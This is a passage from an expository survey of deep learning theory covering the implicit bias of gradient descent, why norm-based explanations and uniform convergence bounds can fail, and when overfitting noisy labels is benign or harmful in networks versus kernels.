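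Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction of the weight vector w converges to the maximum-margin separator, which keeps the nearest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary. For example, if the training inputs are (1, 2) and (3, 4), both labelled +1, the maximum-margin direction is (1, 2), with a margin of √5, or about 2.24. Let u be an example's label times the dot product of w and its input. At w = (2, 4), u is 10 for the first example and 22 for the second. Each example's weight in the gradient is about e^(−u), so the first counts about 163,000 times as much as the second. From then on, the steps point almost exactly along (1, 2), and their sum eventually becomes much larger than the initial w.

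Minimising squared error on the same data gives a different classifier. It must output exactly 1 at both inputs, so w must be (−1, 1), which has a margin of only 0.71. The two classifiers give the new input (1, 0) different labels. The solution therefore depends on the loss as well as the algorithm.

The theorem holds for any starting point and any step size below a limit set by the data and the loss. After t steps, the weights are ŵ·log t plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost every dataset, where ŵ is the shortest vector with yᵢ(ŵ·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example. The loss shrinks like 1/t. The shortfall from the maximum margin shrinks only like 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why test accuracy can keep improving long after a model has fitted its training data. They also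 note that switching to another algorithm, such as Adam, changes the bias.

In classification, maximum margin plays the role that minimum norm plays in regression (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Knowing the solution is useful because standard bounds guarantee a low test error when the margin is large (*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, a 2022 survey). The theorem also applies when fixed features replace x. A random-feature model trained this way finds the maximum-margin classifier in its feature space, which approximates a kernel support vector machine.

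### Stationary points for homogeneous networks

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. A ReLU network with L layers and no biases is homogeneous with power L, so doubling every weight in a three-layer network multiplies the output by eight. Because scaling up the weights scales up the output, the natural measure is the normalised margin, the smallest value of yᵢf(xᵢ; w)/‖w‖ᴸ over the training examples.

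Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, showed that once the logistic loss falls below a threshold, a smoothed version of this margin increases over time. The margin converges to its value at a stationary point (technically, a KKT point) of the problem

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ; w) ≥ 1 for every i.

According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li also saw the smoothed margin grow steadily after interpolation on MNIST and CIFAR.

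Ji and Telgarsky showed in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020) that the direction of the weights converges, which convergence of the margin alone does not guarantee. They also showed that in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between layers, each layer's weight matrix approaches rank one.

The margin problem for a linear classifier is convex, so its only stationary point is the best solution, but a network's margin problem can have many stationary points with very different margins. These theorems don't identify which one training reaches. They show that the network's margin rises, but not that it ends up larger than a kernel's in any useful sense.

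### One network, two margins

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, resolved this ambiguity for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. Their network is

f(x) = (1/m) Σ bⱼσ(aⱼ·(x, 1)),

where (x, 1) is the input with an extra coordinate for the bias. They compared training both layers with training only the outer weights bⱼ, as in a random-feature model. Under the logistic loss, both procedures maximise the smallest yᵢf(xᵢ) among functions with a norm of at most 1, but the norms differ.

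If only the outer weights change, the relevant norm comes from writing the function as

f(x) = ∫ σ(θ·(x, 1)) g(θ) dτ(θ),

where τ is the uniform distribution over unit vectors θ. The F₂ norm is the smallest possible value of √(∫ g² dτ). This is the norm of a fixed kernel, the average of σ(θ·(x, 1))σ(θ·(x′, 1)) over random θ.

If both layers change, one instead writes

f(x) = ∫ σ(θ·(x, 1)) dν(θ),

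where ν can place any positive or negative weight on any neuron, including a large weight on just one. The F₁ norm, or variation norm, is the smallest possible total of the absolute weights. (Chizat and Bach's own definition for ReLU networks agrees with this one up to a factor of 2.)

For example, suppose there are only 10,000 possible neurons, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. A function that gives each neuron a weight of 1/10,000 has an F₁ norm and an F₂ norm of 1. A function that puts a weight of 1 on a single neuron also has an F₁ norm of 1, but its g is 10,000 at that neuron and zero elsewhere, so its F₂ norm is √(10,000²/10,000) = 100. The kernel norm (F₂) therefore penalises functions that rely on a few neurons, even though a target with a few relevant directions calls for such a function.

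The F₁ norm arises from the way each neuron's contribution is split between the two layers. That contribution depends on the product |bⱼ|·‖aⱼ‖, while the neuron adds bⱼ² + ‖aⱼ‖² to the squared length of the weights. A product of 4 adds 8 if both factors are 2, but 17 if they are 1 and 4. The smallest possible addition is always twice the product, reached when the factors are equal, so the shortest weights for a given function are those with the smallest total product, which is the F₁ norm. With frozen hidden weights, only Σ bⱼ² counts, and it is smallest when the function is spread over many neurons.

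The theorem for training both layers has several conditions:

- The network is infinitely wide, and training takes infinitesimally small steps.
- The initial neurons cover every direction.
- The relative weights of the neurons and of the training examples settle down as training continues. Chizat and Bach assume this and leave its proof open.
- The neurons are smooth. The squared ReLU qualifies, but for the ordinary ReLU they have only a partial result, for a continuous distribution of inputs and under an extra assumption that they consider arguably too strong.

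Under these conditions, training reaches a global maximum of the F₁ margin, even though the training problem isn't convex. The theorem gives no estimate of the width or time needed. Telgarsky notes in slides that the F₁ problem is NP-hard, so a fast guarantee for every dataset is unlikely. When only the last layer is trained, Chizat and Bach proved that the margin approaches its maximum at a rate of 1/√t.

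### How the two guarantees depend on dimension

Suppose all inputs have length at most R. Project them onto the r-dimensional subspace that best separates the two classes, and let Δᵣ be the distance that remains between the classes. Chizat and Bach proved that the F₁ maximum-margin classifier then has an error rate of at most about

(C/√n) · (R/Δᵣ)^((r+3)/2),

where C depends on r. This leaves out smaller terms and an arbitrarily small increase in the exponent. The same bound holds for the F₂ classifier, but only with r equal to the full input dimension d.

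If the inputs have 15 dimensions and two of them separate the classes, the exponent is 2.5 for the network and 9 for the kernel. With R/Δ = 10 in both cases, the factors are 316 and one billion, although the constants differ too. The network's exponent doesn't depend on d, but R can grow with d, and it did in the experiments.

Both results are upper bounds, so they don't prove a separation, because the kernel may predict better than its bound guarantees. Chizat and Bach also ran experiments with ReLU networks of 1,000 hidden neurons. Two coordinates placed each input in one of nine discs, each disc had a randomly assigned class, and the other coordinates were noise. In high dimensions, training both layers gave a lower test error than training only the last.

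Another of their runs, in two dimensions, started from very large weights and used a small initial step size. The classifier first approached the maximum-margin solution for the NTK and later moved to the F₁ solution. Under the logistic loss, the weights keep growing after the network has fitted the data, so a network can start lazy and later learn features. A comparison with kernels can therefore depend on when training stops.

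### A proved gap, with an explicit penalty

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, proved that a network can need fewer examples than its NTK, but they added a small penalty on the squared length of the weights. In their problem, the first two coordinates of an input are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) if the label is +1, and (0, 1) or (0, −1) if it is −1. The other d − 2 coordinates are random signs. Four ReLU neurons compute the label exactly:

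y = σ(x₁) + σ(−x₁) − σ(x₂) − σ(−x₂).

Wei and colleagues showed that, for any homogeneous network, the normalised margin at the global minimum of the penalised logistic loss approaches its largest possible value as the penalty shrinks to zero. On their problem, this minimum has an error rate of at most order √(d/n), so a number of examples proportional to d is enough for a low error rate. With fewer than about d² examples, any predictor built from the NTK has an error rate above a fixed positive constant, because to fit the training labels it has to rely heavily on random features that mix in the noise coordinates. The d² threshold is also consistent with the degree barrier for rotation-invariant kernels, since the label here equals the quadratic function x₁² − x₂².

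Unlike Chizat and Bach's comparison, this one includes a lower bound for the kernel, but the bound covers only the NTK of this architecture, with any relative scaling of its two layers. The network's guarantee applies to a global minimum, which gradient descent may not find. Wei and colleagues proved that a noisy version of gradient descent finds it in a polynomial number of steps if the network is infinitely wide and its neurons are smooth, which excludes the ReLU. This advantage over the kernel is proved only with explicit regularisation, because without the penalty Lyu and Li's theorem guarantees no more than a stationary point of the same margin problem.

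### When every norm grows

Researchers hoped that gradient descent on squared error would also lead networks to a minimum-norm solution, perhaps under an unfamiliar norm, and they tested the idea on matrix factorisation. Gradient descent from small weights tends towards low-rank solutions there. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that this happens because it minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Minimising this norm often gives a low-rank matrix.

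Minimising rank and minimising nuclear norm can give different solutions. In the earlier example, with first row (1, 2) and second row (2, ?), the matrix has rank one only if the missing entry is 4, but its nuclear norm is smallest when that entry is 1.

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found an even simpler matrix for which no norm works. The top-right and bottom-left entries are 1, the bottom-right entry is 0, and the top-left entry is missing. The argument has four steps:

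1. Any matrix that fits has determinant (top left × 0) − (1 × 1) = −1, whatever the missing entry is.
2. Razin and Cohen proved that the determinant of the product of the weight matrices never changes sign under infinitesimally small steps, if the layers start out balanced (a condition that small random weights approximately satisfy). With common random starting weights, it is positive half of the time.
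3. If the determinant is positive, the top-left entry times the bottom-right entry must exceed the product of the other two. Once the other two have reached 0.99 and the bottom-right entry is down to 0.01, the top-left entry must be above 0.98/0.01 = 98.
4. As the fit improves, the bottom-right entry approaches 0 and the product of the other two approaches 1. The missing entry therefore grows without limit, and so does every norm of the matrix.

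The solution that minimises common norms sets the missing entry to 0, which makes both singular values 1. If the missing entry is 100, the singular values are about 100 and 0.01, so the matrix is almost rank one. Here gradient descent moves towards low rank and does nothing to keep the norm small.

The result assumes that the training loss reaches zero in the limit. Razin and Cohen proved that it does for two factors whose product starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix, and saw the same in experiments with other depths and starting weights. The unlimited growth also depends on the bottom-right entry being exactly 0. If it were 0.01, the missing entry could stay finite, but it would have to be at least 100.

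They proposed rank as a better description of the bias. In their experiments, gradient descent also favoured low rank in tensor factorisation, which corresponds to a type of nonlinear network, and *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (2022) gives some positive results for deep ReLU networks. A preference for low rank would clearly distinguish these models from models with fixed features. For example, a linear model with one weight per matrix entry, trained from zero, leaves every missing entry at 0. Whether the low-rank solution is better depends on whether the true matrix has low rank.

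### A single neuron without a regularisation function

Perhaps some function of the weights other than a norm could describe the bias. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, ruled this out for a single ReLU neuron, σ(w·x), trained from zero with infinitesimally small steps. Their example has three training examples:

| Input | Label |
|---|---|
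| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, γ, γ) | 0 |

For every γ ≥ 0, the weights (5, −1, s) fit all three labels whenever s ≤ 0. The shortest of these solutions has s = 0. Gradient descent reaches that solution if γ = 0, but ends near s = −0.04 if γ = 1, near −0.11 if γ = 2 and near −0.21 if γ = 5.

Early in training, the neuron's output on the third example is positive, so gradient descent pushes the third weight down. Once the second and third weights add up to less than zero, the ReLU outputs 0 on that example, which matches the label. The example then stops affecting training, and the third weight stops changing. How far the third weight falls depends on γ.

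If a function R(w) described the bias, gradient descent would reach the interpolating solution with the smallest R. All these solutions fit all these datasets, so R would have to be the same for each of them. Vardi and Shamir rotated and rescaled the data to show that R must have the same value for every nonzero w, so minimising R can't favour one nonzero solution over another.

For a network with one hidden ReLU neuron and a trained outer weight, they found that R can express only that the two layers have equal norms, which has little bearing on generalisation. This result depends on an assumption about where training ends, which they checked numerically but didn't prove.

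The impossibility applies only to an exact rule that ignores the data, so a rule that depends on the data in some simple way remains possible. Vardi and Shamir also proved that if a single ReLU neuron trained from zero fits the data, its final weights are at most twice as long as the shortest solution. The distance from the weights to any exact solution never increases during training, so the weights end up no farther from the shortest solution than they started, and the factor of 2 follows from the triangle inequality. This is enough for a useful generalisation bound when the shortest solution is short.

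These results are hard to combine with the earlier comparisons because the two often use different losses. The margin theorems concern the logistic loss, but many of the kernel benchmarks and most of the theorems on index models use squared error. Bartlett and colleagues reviewed cases in which gradient methods minimise a known norm under squared error, and all of them involve linear functions, though some of these functions depend nonlinearly on their parameters.

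### Step size and the path of training

Most of these theorems assume very small steps. For linear classifiers, *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) notes that gradient descent reaches the same direction for any sufficiently small step size. Lee and colleagues found that practical networks are often trained with steps large enough to change their tangent kernel substantially, which the theorems for infinitesimal steps don't cover.

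*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends a formula by Domingos to training with finite steps. Domingos's formula assumes infinitesimally small steps and expresses a prediction through the changing tangent kernel, by adding up the prediction's changes over training. The paper derives similar ones for stochastic gradient descent, momentum and Adam. These formulas describe the average prediction over the random choice of examples, with an error proportional to the learning rate. Momentum carries earlier gradients forward with decaying weight, and Adam changes how much each direction of the tangent features counts. The proofs require smooth networks, so they exclude ReLU networks.

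The kernel in such a formula depends on the labels and on the whole course of training, so it isn't a fixed kernel. The formula also gives no criterion for choosing among the interpolating solutions.

### Why naming the solution may not be enough

If we knew that gradient descent finds a solution with a small norm, the usual next step would be uniform convergence. This bounds the difference between training and test error for all functions with that norm at once, including the one training reaches.

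Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, first tested such bounds on MNIST. They trained networks with five layers of width 1,024, one example at a time, until the networks classified 99% of the training images correctly by a fixed margin. As the number of examples n grew, the test error fell like n^(−0.43), but two well-known bounds grew at least like n^0.68. Ten times as much data cut the error by a factor of 2.7 but raised the bounds by at least 4.8 times. The bounds grew because the weights moved farther from their starting point when there was more data. This problem was less severe with larger batches.

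Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that even a tighter norm can fail to give a useful bound. They constructed problems for a linear classifier and for wide networks in which gradient descent reaches a test error of at most a small ε. Even when they applied uniform convergence only to the classifiers that gradient descent produces, all with a test error of at most ε, the resulting bound on the gap between training and test error was at least 1 − ε, which guarantees almost nothing.

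This is possible because, for each of these classifiers, there is a dataset as likely as its training set that it gets almost entirely wrong. A uniform convergence bound has to cover that pair, even though gradient descent never produces that classifier from that dataset. The result doesn't rule out uniform convergence for training with an explicit penalty, such as the one Wei and colleagues used.

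Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, objected that these examples rule out only two-sided bounds. In each example, a good classifier performs badly on some dataset, but guaranteeing good predictions requires only that bad classifiers rarely perform well on their training data.

Bartlett and Long then proved a different limit on generalisation bounds, for minimum-norm linear regression with noisy labels. Their result covers any bound that depends only on the fitted model, the number of examples n and the desired confidence, provided the bound holds for a broad set of data distributions and does not worsen too quickly with more data. For some quite ordinary distributions, the model's error above the best possible shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, yet at most sample sizes the bound stays above a fixed constant at least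 half of the time.

The proof compares two situations that produce statistically indistinguishable models. In the first, test inputs are always new, and the noise the model has fitted does little harm. In the second, inputs come from a limited set, so many test inputs also appeared in training. On an input seen once in training, the model repeats the noise in that label. If the noise has variance v, the model's expected squared error on a fresh label is 2v, twice the best possible. A bound that depends only on the model can't be systematically smaller in the first situation, so it must allow for the larger error in the second.

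The main alternative to uniform convergence is algorithmic stability, which measures how much a model's predictions change when one training example is replaced. Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, sketches a proof that one form of this approach also gives uninformative bounds for some interpolating models that predict well.

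Bartlett and Long's result concerns a solution that can be specified exactly, in a fixed-feature model rather than a trained network. Kernel analyses avoid the problem by making assumptions about the inputs, particularly about how much the features vary in each direction. When a network learns its features, those variances change during training, so assumptions about the inputs alone don't determine them.

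## Whether the advantage survives fitting noisy labels

How much a model's features vary in each direction also determines whether it can fit wrong labels without predicting worse. This matters for the comparison with kernels because most proofs of a network's advantage cover networks that have not fitted noise, and fitting noise could remove the advantage.

Overfitting is benign if a model fits every noisy label and its test error still approaches the best possible as the training set grows. It is catastrophic if the model does no better than chance, and tempered if the result lies in between. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) defines benign overfitting separately for regression and classification, and the two definitions can differ greatly. Suppose an input's correct label is +1, but noise turns 10% of such labels into −1. Under squared error, the best prediction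 is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A model that outputs 0.1 still predicts the right class, because 0.1 is positive, but its excess squared error is (0.8 − 0.1)² = 0.49.

### A simple part and a spiky part

One can make any good predictor interpolate the training data by adding a spike at each training input, just tall enough to reach that input's label. If the spikes are narrow, new inputs rarely land on one, so the predictions hardly change.

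Bartlett and colleagues illustrate this with the Nadaraya–Watson method, which predicts a weighted average of nearby labels. Suppose a training input at distance r from the new input gets a weight of r⁻ᵃ if r is less than some radius h, and no weight otherwise. The weight is infinite at r = 0, so the method reproduces every training label exactly. If a is between 0 and d/2, where d is the input dimension, and h is well chosen, the method still achieves the best possible worst-case error rate for functions of a given smoothness. The radius controls how much the method smooths the data, but the training error is zero for every h, so it can't be used to tell whether h is too large or too small.

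Minimum-norm regression has no such radius, and its spikes come from low-variance features. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten strong features with variance 1 and 100,000 weak features with variance 0.0001, all independent. The weak features of one input form a vector with squared length of about 10. For two different inputs, the inner product of these vectors is only about √100,000 × 0.0001, or 0.032.

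The model can therefore correct an error of size e at one training input by adding e/10 times that input's weak-feature vector to its weights. This changes the prediction at a new input by only about 0.0032e. The 1,000 corrections have random signs, so together they change the prediction by about √1,000 × 0.0032e, or 0.1e. Fitting the noise adds about 1% of the noise variance to the squared error.

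In general, let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the features in decreasing order, and let k be the number of strong ones. If the remaining features are numerous and weak enough, the noise adds at most a constant times

(noise variance) × (k/n + n·Σλᵢ²/(Σλᵢ)²),

where both sums run over the weak features. In the example, both terms in the second bracket equal 0.01. With 2,000 weak features instead of 100,000, the second term would be 0.5. For Gaussian features, Bartlett and colleagues give a lower bound of the same form, so this condition is close to exact.

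The weak features also act like a ridge penalty equal to the sum of their variances. Here that sum is 10, so the penalty shrinks the strong features' coefficients by about 1%. Bartlett and colleagues call this self-induced regularisation. Unlike implicit regularisation, it comes from the data distribution.

For many kernels, the strong features are low-degree polynomials, and high-degree ones fit the noise. Suppose the inputs have d independent coordinates and the number of training examples, n, is between dᵏ and dᵏ⁺¹. Then the noise adds at most a constant times σ²(dᵏ/n + n/dᵏ⁺¹) to the test error, where σ² is the noise variance. For k = 1, d = 10,000 and a million examples, the sum in parentheses is 0.02. It rises to about 1 near n = d or n = d².

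A kernel can therefore fit noise with little increase in test error, but it does so using the same high-degree polynomials that it has too few examples to learn. If the target has a high-degree part, the kernel still misses it. A network that learns this part can keep its advantage as long as fitting the noise also adds little to its own test error.

### Why low dimension makes the spikes harmful

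With one-dimensional inputs, the minimum-norm solution for the Laplacian kernel looks like a rope hanging between the training points. If the kernel is very wide, the solution becomes a series of straight lines joining neighbouring points. Suppose the true function is zero and the label noise has variance v. At a fraction t of the way between two neighbouring points, the prediction has variance ((1 − t)² + t²)v, which averages 2v/3 over t. More data bring the points closer together but don't change this average.

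If the kernel is very narrow, the fitted function drops to zero between the training points, so it misses the true function there. No intermediate width solves the problem. Bartlett and colleagues cite a theorem showing that, for smooth targets in any fixed odd dimension, the excess error stays above a positive constant even if one chooses the width after seeing the data.

Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, proved a more general result. A Sobolev norm measures the size of a function and its derivatives up to some order, so smooth functions have small norms. For a range of these norms, every interpolating function whose norm is within a constant factor of the smallest possible has an excess error above a positive constant, however many examples there are. The proof has three steps:

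1. Placing a smooth bump at each training input gives one interpolating function, and its norm is an upper limit on the smallest norm.
2. A fixed share of the training inputs have noisy labels and lie reasonably far from their neighbours.
3. A function with such a small norm can't return quickly from a wrong label to the right value, so it predicts badly in a small region around each of these inputs.

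Each region has a volume of about 1/n, but the number of regions is proportional to n, so their total volume doesn't shrink. Sharper spikes would do less damage but require a larger norm, so choosing the smoothest exact fit doesn't guarantee good predictions. Classical theorems connect the simplicity of a whole class of models to generalisation, but Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that no such theorem covers the simplicity of a single interpolating model.

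Karhadkar and colleagues' theorem concerns smooth functions, however they were produced, so it applies to a trained network only if training finds a function with a nearly minimal Sobolev norm. They also cite a result for networks with one hidden layer, where the correct label is the same for every input and noise flips some labels. Overfitting was benign if the dimension was at least of order n² log n, but only tempered in one dimension. For kernels, they cite a case in which interpolation works with a suitable bandwidth, so it doesn't always fail.

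These results pose a problem for networks that learn features. Their advantage comes from reducing a high-dimensional input to a few relevant directions, but a model that used only those directions would have to fit the noise in a low-dimensional space. To keep its advantage, a network has to predict with the relevant directions and fit the noise using the others.

### Learning first and fitting noise later

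Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, studied whether a network can do both. Their network is

f(x) = (1/m) Σ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x),

with m hidden neurons. Gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps trains both layers on the squared error, while every wⱼ keeps a length of 1. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels are y = φ(u·x) plus noise with variance τ², where u is an unknown direction and φ has a linear part. All the outer weights aⱼ start at the same value.

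The number of examples is n = αmd for a fixed α, so wider networks also get more data. With α = 0.3, 100 neurons and 1,000 input dimensions, there are 30,000 examples and 100,000 hidden weights.

For each training example, the error y − f(x) is a random function of the weights. Montanari and Urbani replaced these functions with Gaussian ones with the same means and covariances. They then used dynamical mean field theory, a method from statistical physics. When n and d are large, it reduces training to equations for a few quantities: the typical outer weight a, the alignment v between the hidden weights and u, and the overlaps between hidden weights at different times.

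They solved these equations numerically and worked out how the solutions behave when m is large. In simulations, real networks trained by stochastic gradient descent followed the solutions closely, although the theory assumes Gaussian errors and infinitesimal steps.

If the outer weights start at a size that doesn't depend on m, training has three phases:

1. At times of order 1, the hidden weights turn towards u, and training and test error fall together. If the neurons' nonlinear function matches φ, the squared test error approaches τ², the lowest possible value.
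2. Between times of order 1 and order m, the test error stays roughly constant. The outer weights slowly grow and the training error slowly falls.
3. From times of order m, the network fits the noise and its training error goes to zero. The alignment with u falls to about 1/√m, and the test error rises to that of a kernel method whose features don't depend on the data.

The delay occurs because fitting noise requires large outer weights. A theorem by Bartlett limits how well such a network can match random labels. The limit is proportional to the average size of the outer weights times √(d/n), and here √(d/n) equals 1/√(αm). To fit noise with standard deviation τ, the outer weights must therefore grow to order τ√m. They grow slowly, and the rest of the network keeps adjusting to them. At any point in the last phase, the errors are close to those of a network whose outer weights are fixed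 at the same size.

As the outer weights grow, the network loses the direction u. The degree-k part of its output in u·x is proportional to a·vᵏ. In the numerical solutions, a·v stays close to 1 in the last phase, which preserves the linear part, but the higher-degree parts shrink. With 10,000 neurons, a might be about 100 and v about 0.01, which makes the quadratic part proportional to 0.01 and the cubic part to 0.0001. The network then keeps little more than the linear part, which is the same limit that the degree barrier sets for rotation-invariant kernels when n is proportional to d.

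In one of Montanari and Urbani's examples, the variance of the noise is 0.09 and that of the nonlinear part of the target is 0.17. The network's squared test error comes close to 0.09 in the first phase. According to their formula for the kernel's error, the final error is between about 0.26 and 0.30, because the network no longer captures the nonlinear part and the fitted noise adds some error.

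Only the early part of this account has been proved. For bounded activation functions, the gap between training and test error is at most a constant times (1 + t)²/√m at time t, so it stays small until times of order m^(1/4). The claim that the network later loses its features rests on the approximate equations and simulations. The finding that overfitting starts later in wider networks assumes that the training set grows with the width, so it doesn't show that widening a network on a fixed dataset delays overfitting.

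### How the initial scale changes the outcome

The network can also start with outer weights of order √m, which makes training lazy at first. It learns the linear part of the target at times of order 1/m. At times of order 1, the hidden weights move much further, but at right angles to u, and the training error falls while the test error stays the same.

If the initial outer weights are above a certain multiple of √m, the network fits all the noise at this stage. Otherwise, the outer weights have to grow first, which takes time of order m and raises the test error further.

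| Training time | Small initial outer weights | Initial outer weights of order √m |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1/m | Little change | Learns the linear part |
| Order 1 | Learns the direction u | Starts to fit noise, test error unchanged |
| Order m | Fits the noise and loses u | Finishes fitting the noise if it hasn't already |

In the wide limit of this model, a network with a small initial scale therefore gains an advantage over fixed kernels but loses it by the time it interpolates the training data, while a network with a large initial scale never has an advantage.

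### Flipped labels in the XOR problem

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* that a network can learn features and fit label noise harmlessly. Their inputs form four clusters in d dimensions. The clusters centred on μ and −μ are labelled +1, and those centred on ν and −ν are labelled −1, where μ and ν are at right angles and equally long. Within each cluster, every coordinate has Gaussian noise with variance 1. Since x and −x are equally likely to have a given label, no linear classifier can beat chance. Noise also flips a small, fixed share of the training labels.

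Gradient descent trains the hidden layer of a ReLU network on the logistic loss, with the outer weights fixed. After one step, the network fits every training label, including the flipped ones, but its test accuracy is close to 50%. Between about n^0.01 and √n steps, where n is the number of training examples, it still fits every training label and also classifies almost all new inputs correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

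This works because the training inputs are almost at right angles to one another. For each training example, the first step adds a multiple of yᵢxᵢ to the hidden weights. At a training input, that input's own term is much larger than all the others combined, so the network reproduces its label. A new input has no term of its own, and the contributions from opposite clusters nearly cancel. Over further steps, the neurons turn towards ±μ and ±ν, so the network classifies new inputs correctly. Here the alignment with the cluster centres is the simple part, and the terms for individual examples are the spikes.

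The theorem applies only when the dimension d is extremely high. It requires |μ|² to be at least C·n^0.51·√d and d to be at least C·n²·|μ|², where C is a large constant. Together, these conditions imply that d must be at least of order n^5.02. Even if C were 1, the theorem would require about 11 billion dimensions for 100 examples. The guarantee also ends after √n steps, which is 100 steps for 10,000 examples. Beyond that, the proof doesn't rule out the flipped examples starting to dominate the gradient.

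Meng, Zou and Cao (2023) found a sharp condition for benign overfitting in a related problem (*Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data*). Each input has two patches. One contains a signal vector μ that determines the label by an XOR rule, and the other contains Gaussian noise with variance σ² per coordinate. A convolutional network applies the same filters to both patches and is trained until the logistic loss is as low as desired.

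If n·|μ|⁴ is above a constant times σ⁴d, the test error is close to the share of flipped labels, the lowest error possible. If it is below a smaller constant times σ⁴d, the error exceeds that share by a fixed amount. The dimension must be at least about n². For 1,000 examples, a million dimensions and σ = 1, the signal must be about 5.6 long, ignoring constants, while the noise patch is about 1,000 long. Linear logistic regression needs the same condition on the much easier task of separating two clusters.

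### Whether a kernel could do the same

Neither XOR result compares the network with a kernel, and in Xu and colleagues' setting a simple fixed kernel also succeeds. One such classifier uses the kernel (x·x′)² and predicts the sign of Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)². For a new input from the cluster around μ, the squared inner product with a training input is about |μ|⁴ if the training input comes from either of the clusters around ±μ, and only about d if it comes from one of the other two. Under the theorem's conditions d is much smaller than |μ|⁴, so the sum has the right sign. At a training input, the input's own term is about d², which exceeds all the others combined, so this classifier also fits the flipped labels.

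The theorem therefore shows that learning features and fitting noise are compatible, but it doesn't show an advantage over kernels. An advantage is more plausible under Meng and colleagues' result. If we sum the same quadratic kernel over all pairs of patches, the signal outweighs the noise only once √n·|μ|⁴ exceeds about σ⁴d. In the example above, this requires a signal length of about 13 instead of 5.6. But this is only one kernel, and Meng and colleagues give no lower bound for kernels in general.

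The proofs that kernels fail on XOR-like data and the theorems on benign overfitting cover different sample sizes. Wei and colleagues prove that a network outperforms its NTK on such data when the labels are clean and the number of examples, n, is between about d and d², where d is the input dimension. The benign overfitting theorems require d to be at least about n², so they apply only when there are far fewer examples than dimensions. Montanari and Urbani do cover sample sizes at which kernels miss part of the target, and there the network loses its advantage.

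### How both results can hold

The table compares the three settings. None of the studies varies these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear how much each matters.

| | Montanari and Urbani | Xu and colleagues | Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples and dimension | n = αmd | d at least about n⁵ | d at least about n² |
| Loss | Squared error | Logistic | Logistic |
| Noise | Added to every label | Flips a small share of labels | Flips a small share of labels |
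| Trained layers | Both | Hidden only | Hidden only |
| Guarantee after fitting the noise | None (equations predict the kernel's error) | Near-optimal accuracy up to √n steps | Near-optimal accuracy if the signal is strong enough |

The most important difference between the XOR problems and Montanari and Urbani's model is probably the ratio of examples to dimensions. In the XOR problems, every training input has a direction almost to itself in which the network can store its label. In Montanari and Urbani's model, many examples share each dimension, and the network can fit them all only with large outer weights. They also studied very wide networks with the outer weights frozen at 1 and pure noise of variance 1 as labels. In the case they examined, the network could fit the noise only if there were fewer than about 1.18 examples per dimension.

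The loss and the type of noise also matter. Under squared error, the network has to match the exact value of every noisy label, and any deviation from the best prediction adds to the test error. In the XOR problems, it only has to match the sign of each training label, and only wrong signs count as test errors. Most labels there are also correct, so they push the network towards the right features even while it memorises the incorrect ones.

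Whether the network finds the relevant directions before or after it fits its training examples depends on the target. Montanari and Urbani assume that φ has a linear part, which gives gradient descent an early signal about u. The XOR data have no such part, because x and −x have the same label, so the network can fit its training examples first. Montanari and Wang observed grokking for the target (u·x)², where the network also fitted its examples first, even without label noise. The delay was longest when the number of examples was just above the threshold for learning u.

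The strength of the signal also matters. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work on the same XOR clusters with a stronger signal, meaning that the centres were farther from the origin. In that work, a network stopped early in training predicted clean test labels perfectly while its training error was still close to the share of flipped labels, so it had learned the clusters before it fitted the noise.

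### Early stopping and single-pass training

In Montanari and Urbani's model, the best time to stop training is the end of the first phase. Stopping then preserves the features and most of the advantage over kernels. The stopping time doesn't have to be precise in a wide network, because the test error stays nearly constant until times of order m.

Kernels and random-feature models can also benefit from early stopping. In *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026), the test error falls and then rises as variance grows, and stronger regularisation limits the rise. A fair comparison therefore allows early stopping or a penalty for both methods. Comparing an early-stopped network with a kernel that has fitted all the noise would exaggerate the benefit of learned features.

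Training accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop training. In Xu and colleagues' problem, stopping as soon as the network fits every training label would leave its test accuracy at chance, although a few more steps would raise that to nearly perfect. In Montanari and Urbani's model, the network has lost the features it learned by the time it fits the training labels perfectly. Accuracy on held-out examples would distinguish the two cases.

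Fitting noisy labels mostly stops being a problem if training uses each example only once, as in much language-model pretraining. The network predicts the label of each new example before that example has influenced the weights, so the average training loss on new examples also estimates the test loss. Feature-learning theorems that assume a single pass apply more directly here than to networks trained to interpolate. However, repeating examples can greatly reduce the number needed to find a hidden direction, and Montanari and Urbani note that several passes help in most applications.

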